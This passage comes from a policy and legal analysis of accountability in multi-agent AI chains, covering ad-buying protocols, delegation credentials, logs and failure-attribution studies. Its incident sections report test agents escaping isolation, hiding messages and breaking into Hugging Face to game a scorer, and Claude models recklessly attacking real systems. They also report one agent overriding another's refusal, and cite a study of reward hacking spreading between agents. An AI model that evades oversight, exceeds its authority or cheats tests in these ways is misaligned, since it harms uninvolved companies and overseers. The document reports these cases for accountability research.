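Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and all the people it affects. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

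The inventory works well for an agent with a fixed set of tools. If an orchestrator finds its own suppliers, nobody can list every connected system in advance, so the provider has to restrict the choice. D could approve every supplier beforehand, but would lose some of the flexibility it is selling. Or it could let the orchestrator request prices from any supplier but send payments and health details only to approved companies. D would do better to enforce these limits outside the model, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

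### Agents that buy advertising

Agents have also begun to enter the advertising market. In October 2025 a group of advertising technology companies that included Yahoo, PubMatic and Scope3 launched the Ad Context Protocol, which builds on MCP. An advertiser's agent can send a seller's agent a brief in ordinary language, receive offers of ad space and place an order. The protocol's backers set up a membership organisation to look after it. A month later IAB Tech Lab, which publishes OpenRTB, released its Agentic RTB Framework for public comment. It lets an exchange or another platform run other companies' software on its own servers during an auction. The number of companies that support each project is a poor guide to how much ad space agents buy.

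Suppose the online therapy company tells its buying agent to reach people in Dublin who may want help with depression. The agent compares ten offers and chooses an audience list from a data company that nobody at the therapy company has heard of. Because the therapy company decided whom to look for, it would probably be a joint controller for the targeting under the CJEU's reasoning about the Facebook page, and it could hardly use the agent's choice of supplier as a defence.

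The order describes a campaign and may contain no personal data. But if the seller fills it through an ordinary auction, the Dublin reader's details still go to all the bidders. IAB Tech Lab's framework could reduce the number of copies of those details, because a bidder's software could calculate a price on the exchange's servers without taking the data away. For this to work, the exchange would have to block the software from sending the data out, which it can't do when the software runs on a bidder's own servers.

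The developers of MCP and A2A are unlikely to be joint controllers under the reasoning the CJEU applied to IAB Europe, which relied partly on IAB Europe's power to enforce binding rules about personal data. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, now hosts both protocols, and a company can use either without joining anything. The organisation behind the Ad Context Protocol is closer to IAB Europe, since it also exists to promote the buying and selling of advertising. It would be closer still if it told members how to handle personal data and expelled those that disobeyed. Even then, it would probably not be responsible for what buyers did with the data afterwards, since the Belgian court found no evidence that IAB Europe controlled the auctions.

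### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents formed a chain that no company had planned. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

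OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could already produce the answers to their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that OpenAI's version of the software didn't make the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack gained them nothing.

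People at OpenAI and Hugging Face learned different parts of the story at different times:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handle the July security incident do not know of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI has a second warning but continues the tests |
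| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes testing | The leaders in charge still don't grasp that agents have been working together |
| 8–13 July | Agents build a new message board and enter Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it detected itself | Hugging Face doesn't know that the agents are OpenAI's |
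| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected | OpenAI doesn't know that it is the source |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and the public | Everyone knows the source |

OpenAI made the models, ran the test and owned the monitoring tools, so nobody had to work through contracts to find the company responsible. But knowledge was scattered inside OpenAI, much as it is among the companies in a supply chain. A single firm may be able to investigate its whole system, but it still has to recognise that something has gone wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises the missed warnings in May and June, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

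No employee chose Hugging Face as a target, and it is hard to say which agent did. OpenAI found that the agents adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because it recognised that its instructions did not cover real outside systems. Another agent then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. Someone who examined only what the first agent did before the order would have found a sensible refusal.

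The attackers reached five of Hugging Face's customer datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also entered the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service. The affected customers and user had no part in OpenAI's test and no way to guard against it.

The public account still depends heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They add that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had far more access than outsiders have had to an ad exchange, but only because OpenAI granted it. The company's August report did not include the exact instructions it had given the agents.

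### The states respond

On 3 August the attorneys general of fifteen states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warning that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them responsibly. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers. They described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key. The outside investigators later disputed this, but the motive makes little difference to Hugging Face's losses.

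California had not signed the letter, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

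Like the American lawsuit over Google's promise not to sell personal information, the claim about misleading statements rests on the company's own words. The figures of 80 and 27 would strongly support the claim if both use the same definition of an incident. The nuisance claim seems harder to prove, because California must show that OpenAI's tests interfered with rights the public shares.

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the warnings in May and June support that view. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He also said the lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That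 argument may not help OpenAI much in court, because the problem is more foreseeable when other laboratories have it too.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Counting each person misled as a separate violation could make the total far larger. Bonta has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more than the penalties.

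Bonta could not rely on SB 53, California's reporting law for advanced AI, because the attack caused neither injury nor catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Excluding tests makes sense while the danger stays inside the laboratory, because the law should not discourage developers from looking for it, but it makes much less sense once a test has damaged another company.

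Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to a state office, not the public. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, so a hacked company must disclose more than the company whose agents hacked it. The EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal model either, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had not released it, and the AI Act's duties for model makers generally apply to models on the market.

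### Anthropic and its evaluation partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, supplied the test environments, and Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the environments connected to the internet without either knowing.

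The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have complained. One was a security company that the model had never targeted or identified.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents differ from OpenAI's in several ways that affect responsibility:

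| | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the test | OpenAI | Anthropic and an outside partner |
| Agents involved | About 700 in the attack | One at a time, in seven separate runs |
| Access to the internet | The agents got around the isolation | A mistake had left it open |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Time until the developer found out | About a week | Up to about seven months |

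In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which put most of the blame on how the companies had set up the tests. It relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had favoured interpretations that let them continue.

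In these experiments, Anthropic restarted the models partway through an incident and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised it. None of the original prompts had stated which systems were off limits, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. In a different incident, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when there were clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions would have been a weaker protection there, so the model's training was a larger part of the problem.

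Anthropic wrote both the instructions and the training programme, so this distinction doesn't shift any blame to Irregular. It would matter if one company had trained the model and another had written the prompt. Irregular could have closed the connection, Anthropic could have checked that it was closed, and either could have read the logs sooner. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to get things fixed, but it doesn't settle how the two companies should share the cost of any compensation.

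Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company now asks every outside organisation to accept when testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These partners should confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, tell the model explicitly what it may and may not do, and monitor the test so that they can stop it. This goes further than the paper check that Healthline must make of its advertising partners, because a tester can examine a sealed environment directly. Anthropic admitted that its earlier monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

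### Can the fault lie between the agents?

Both companies found faults in their models, but the messages among OpenAI's agents suggest that a group might behave badly even when its members rarely do so alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

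Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so that a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade any program written specially to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct work and fail, or report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could also see a record of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most:

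| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that work passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats it examined, yet about a third of the agents that saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents a working method as well as a sign of approval. A warning from an honest agent helped mainly when it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

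Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

These results make it harder to assign fault by testing each supplier's agent separately. Suppose the travel company tests an agent like these before using it and sees it cheat 7% of the time. That test would greatly underestimate the risk if the agent later joined a chain in which another company's agent had cheated and the system had accepted the result. The tested agent's maker could point to the low rate of cheating in the test, and the other company could say that it never told anyone to copy its agent.

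The model still matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Developers can therefore do something about the problem, and the group's influence doesn't fully excuse them. People also created the conditions for the cheating by setting a faulty test and telling agents that work which passed it would be accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often this happens in commercial chains.

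Whoever runs the shared record is probably best placed to prevent the spread. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the acceptance. In the travel example, D could do this for the agents that report to its orchestrator, but not for those the comparison site hires on its own.

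## Can technical records show who did what?

Suppose the newer booking assistant passes the Lisbon booking to a comparison site's agent, which passes it to a wholesaler's agent, and the hotel again receives a note that mentions the customer's epilepsy. An investigator would want to know which component wrote the note, who had allowed it to share health details, and what information and instructions it had at the time. The investigator would also need a reason to trust the records used to establish these facts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, tools for identifying an agent and its authority are at an early stage, and nobody yet knows whether they will work at scale.

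### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier is a code attached to what an agent sends, such as a message or an order. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that such a code could link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and the company that runs it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single instances of a system, such as one chat session. They compared this with aviation, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type.

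In the Lisbon case, the hotel could give the investigator the code on the booking, and the wholesaler could use it to find the session in which the agent wrote the note. If the agent had written similar notes in other sessions, the agent itself would be a more likely cause than anything unusual in this customer's request.

An identifier is weak evidence by itself because someone can steal it, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out. The identifier also doesn't show that the customer gave the agent permission to act.

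### Signed delegation

Many people give their passwords to agents. If the customer does this, the hotel's log will show that she made the booking herself. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that sharing credentials this way makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Software often uses a long code called an API key instead of a password, but anyone with a copy of the key can use it.

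Signed delegation gives the agent its own credential, which names both the agent and the person it acts for. The credential carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. If someone alters the credential, the signature no longer matches.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could build on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. The customer would log in to an identity provider, register the assistant as her agent, and issue a token stating what it may do for her. A hotel could then check her identity and the assistant's permission with the provider.

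When one agent hires another, the permission has to pass along the chain. Under *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, systems would have to check the entire chain, and no agent could pass on more authority than it had received. With invented limits, the record for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

| Entry | From | To | Permission | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
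| 1 | Customer | Assistant, session 5521 | Book two nights and an airport ride for less than €600 | Customer |
| 2 | Assistant | Comparison site's agent | Book a ground-floor room for up to €420; share no health details | D |
| 3 | Comparison site's agent | Wholesaler's agent | Book a ground-floor room for up to €400; share no health details | Comparison site |
| 4 | Assistant | E's payment tool | Charge €400 once | D |

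With all four entries, the investigator can see that the wholesaler's agent received an instruction not to share health details and shared them anyway. If the comparison site leaves out entry 3, the investigator knows only what D told the comparison site and what the hotel received. The comparison site may have dropped the restriction, or the wholesaler's agent may have ignored it, so each company can blame the other. The hotel also can't confirm that the wholesaler was acting for this customer.

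Entry 4 would help explain a double charge. If D signed one permission for one payment and E's tool took two payments, E's tool exceeded its authority. If D's orchestrator signed two permissions, the mistake started in the orchestrator.

A and C don't appear in the record because nobody delegated a task to them. But A's model or C's instructions may have led the assistant to pass on the diagnosis.

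*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, found no widely deployed token that carries a delegation chain others can verify. OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to consent and permission passes only once, from one client to one service. Neither condition holds when an assistant delegates tasks to other agents while the customer is at work. Asking her to approve every step would not solve the problem. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking, and approval given that way would be poor evidence of what she wanted.

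### Logs and lists of components

An event log records what a system did and when. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep such logs automatically. Providers and deployers must normally store the logs they control for at least six months. These duties will apply to hiring tools from December 2027, but not to the booking assistant.

Six months may be too short, because an injured person normally has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive. A company could lawfully delete its log long before she goes to court. The AI Act also doesn't require companies to use a shared reference number, which an investigator would need to match D's request with E's payment. PwC's trouble with mismatched advertising records suggests how much work it could take to match records without one.

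A component list, which security engineers call a software bill of materials, lists a product's parts and their versions. For the assistant, a full list would include A's model, C's adapted version, D's orchestrator and E's payment tool. If the notes to hotels began on the day the version of A's model changed, the investigator would know to check that model first.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to draw up such lists, but the lists need only cover top-level components, so the travel company's list might stop at C and D, the suppliers it already knows. A list is also of little use if A can change a hosted model without changing its version number, or if the orchestrator finds its own suppliers.

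### Registering each layer

Blycha and colleagues propose combining several of these records in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Companies would register each AI system and dataset and link it to a person or company legally responsible for it. Each agent would carry a signed credential. If an orchestrator created a sub-agent, the sub-agent's credential would appear under the orchestrator's entry, and the company behind the orchestrator would remain answerable even after the sub-agent no longer existed. The credential would also show whether an agent's model could change, so a bank could refuse to deal with agents whose models were not fixed.

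The proposal deals with missing entries by making both sides of a transaction report it. After their agents dealt with each other, the comparison site and the wholesaler would each sign a statement of the rules it applied and the decision it reached. Each statement would include a digest, a short code computed from the text of the exchange. Altering the text would change the code. Software would compare the two statements. If they disagreed, or one was still missing after a grace period, the system would record this against both companies.

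This is harsh on a company that filed its own statement, though the contract between the two companies would determine the consequences. But it gives the wholesaler a reason to make sure the comparison site reports too. If neither company filed a statement, there would be nothing to compare, so the scheme depends on hotels and banks refusing to deal with unregistered agents. The scheme could also require every named party to approve selected actions in advance. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing among their open questions, so there is no evidence yet that the scheme would work between companies that distrust each other.

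### Official work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST is still deciding what to build. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, proposed a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre to test how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means keeping proof of an action so that whoever took it cannot later deny it. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

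In mid-November the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described a "potential" project and invited comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for AI.) NIST has made more progress on narrower questions, and in September it finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026).

The project may leave out the most difficult case, which is outside agents from untrusted sources. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, says the project concerns agents used within organisations and does not aim to cover outside ones, though later work might. D's orchestrator could meet such an outside agent when looking for a hotel room. The US government has a similar problem with its own AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies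 had no unified system for identifying them, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Advice on keeping evidence is also voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published in October 2026 with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, tells companies that train or test highly capable agents to collect and retain evidence of incidents. It also recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. A gateway can record what an agent sent even if the agent's own account is incomplete.

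### Finding the fault in a complete record

Even if every company hands over accurate logs, someone still has to work out from them which mistake caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that required web searches and similar tasks. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, looking for the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion.

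The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps the methods almost never found the right step. But across many failures of one system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most of them. A regulator with hundreds of complaints could use that kind of result, even if the result couldn't settle one customer's case.

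Missing information explains some of the errors. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 220 other failures and recorded what each agent had received as well as what it produced. With full records, their method found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

Better methods have helped too. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects and picks the one that decided the outcome. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) adds a check on how each agent used what it received, because an agent can misread correct information. In one of its examples, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent reported Honolulu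 and Quincy.

| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 natural failures, with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 as Zhang and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58 of those 184, all from one hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
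| Guo and colleagues | 811 planted errors in the same hand-built system | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The studies differed in their models and in whether the software knew the correct answer to the task, so small differences in scores mean little. The gap between the last two rows is too large to dismiss. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers plant an error by inserting one mistake into a successful run and keeping the run if it then fails. This makes the cause certain, but an inserted mistake may be easier to spot than a natural one. Accuracy on the planted errors also fell to 56.1% when agents took more than seven steps. The high scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the software would perform on real accidents.

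Newer models have not solved the problem by themselves. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and found the right step in 29.3% of the hand-built system's natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the position of the labelled mistakes can distort scores, because a method may do well by guessing where in a log mistakes usually occur.

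The researchers also disagree about whom to blame. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake, whereas Chen and colleagues blame a later component if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Suppose D's orchestrator wrongly repeats a payment request and E's tool was supposed to reject repeats. D is responsible under the first definition and E under the second. The choice between them depends on what each company had a duty to do, so better software can't settle it.

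A court shouldn't treat an accuracy of 72.3% across a test set as a 72.3% chance that the software is right about a particular customer's case. Naming the agent also doesn't settle which company caused its mistake.

### Who checks the record?

Nobody in these experiments had a reason to falsify the logs, but a company facing a lawsuit might. Advertising relied on records such as sellers.json and the TC String, which were made by the parties they could incriminate, and hardly anyone had a duty to check them. Digital signatures would have solved only part of the problem, because a signature shows who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but a company can still sign a false entry.

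Road transport offers a better model. Lorries in the EU carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records driving times. Its records can be used as evidence against the driver and the haulage company. Approved workshops must inspect it at least every two years, officers can check it at the roadside, and tampering carries penalties. Some hauliers still cheat, but they have to evade both the workshops and the officers.

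Records of agents' actions would need similar protection. An independent body should hold a digest of each log, which is enough to show whether the log has changed if the company must also keep the original. The body doesn't need every conversation. Blycha and colleagues argue that whoever keeps the records should owe a court or regulator duties of accuracy and confidentiality that customers can't remove by contract. They would let a company hold its own records, which seems less safe than involving an independent body.

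Penalties have to exceed what a company could save by cheating. If a log would prove that D owes €60,000, a €10,000 fine for losing it leaves D better off losing it. Courts can reduce that temptation if they have the power to presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, but only after someone has sued. Regulators need a right to inspect samples of the logs before anyone complains. They also need money for inspections, perhaps from a fee on each registered system, so that the inspectors' income doesn't depend on pleasing one company.

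Better records can also expose information that companies and customers have reason to protect. When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs but kept its output and the system's description, accuracy in finding the right step fell from 30% to 19%. In the booking assistant, those inputs would include C's instructions, which C may consider a trade secret, and everything the customer wrote about her health.

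Identifiers create another privacy risk. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that an OAuth token can't link an agent's activity across the different businesses it deals with, and suggests that an identifier could fill such gaps. But if the hotel, the taxi firm and a pharmacy all received the same identifier, they could combine their files on the customer, much as advertising companies do after matching cookies. The agent could instead use a different identifier with each business, so that only the independent record holder could link them. The record holder would then know every business the agent had contacted, so it would need strict limits on how long it kept the links and who could use them.
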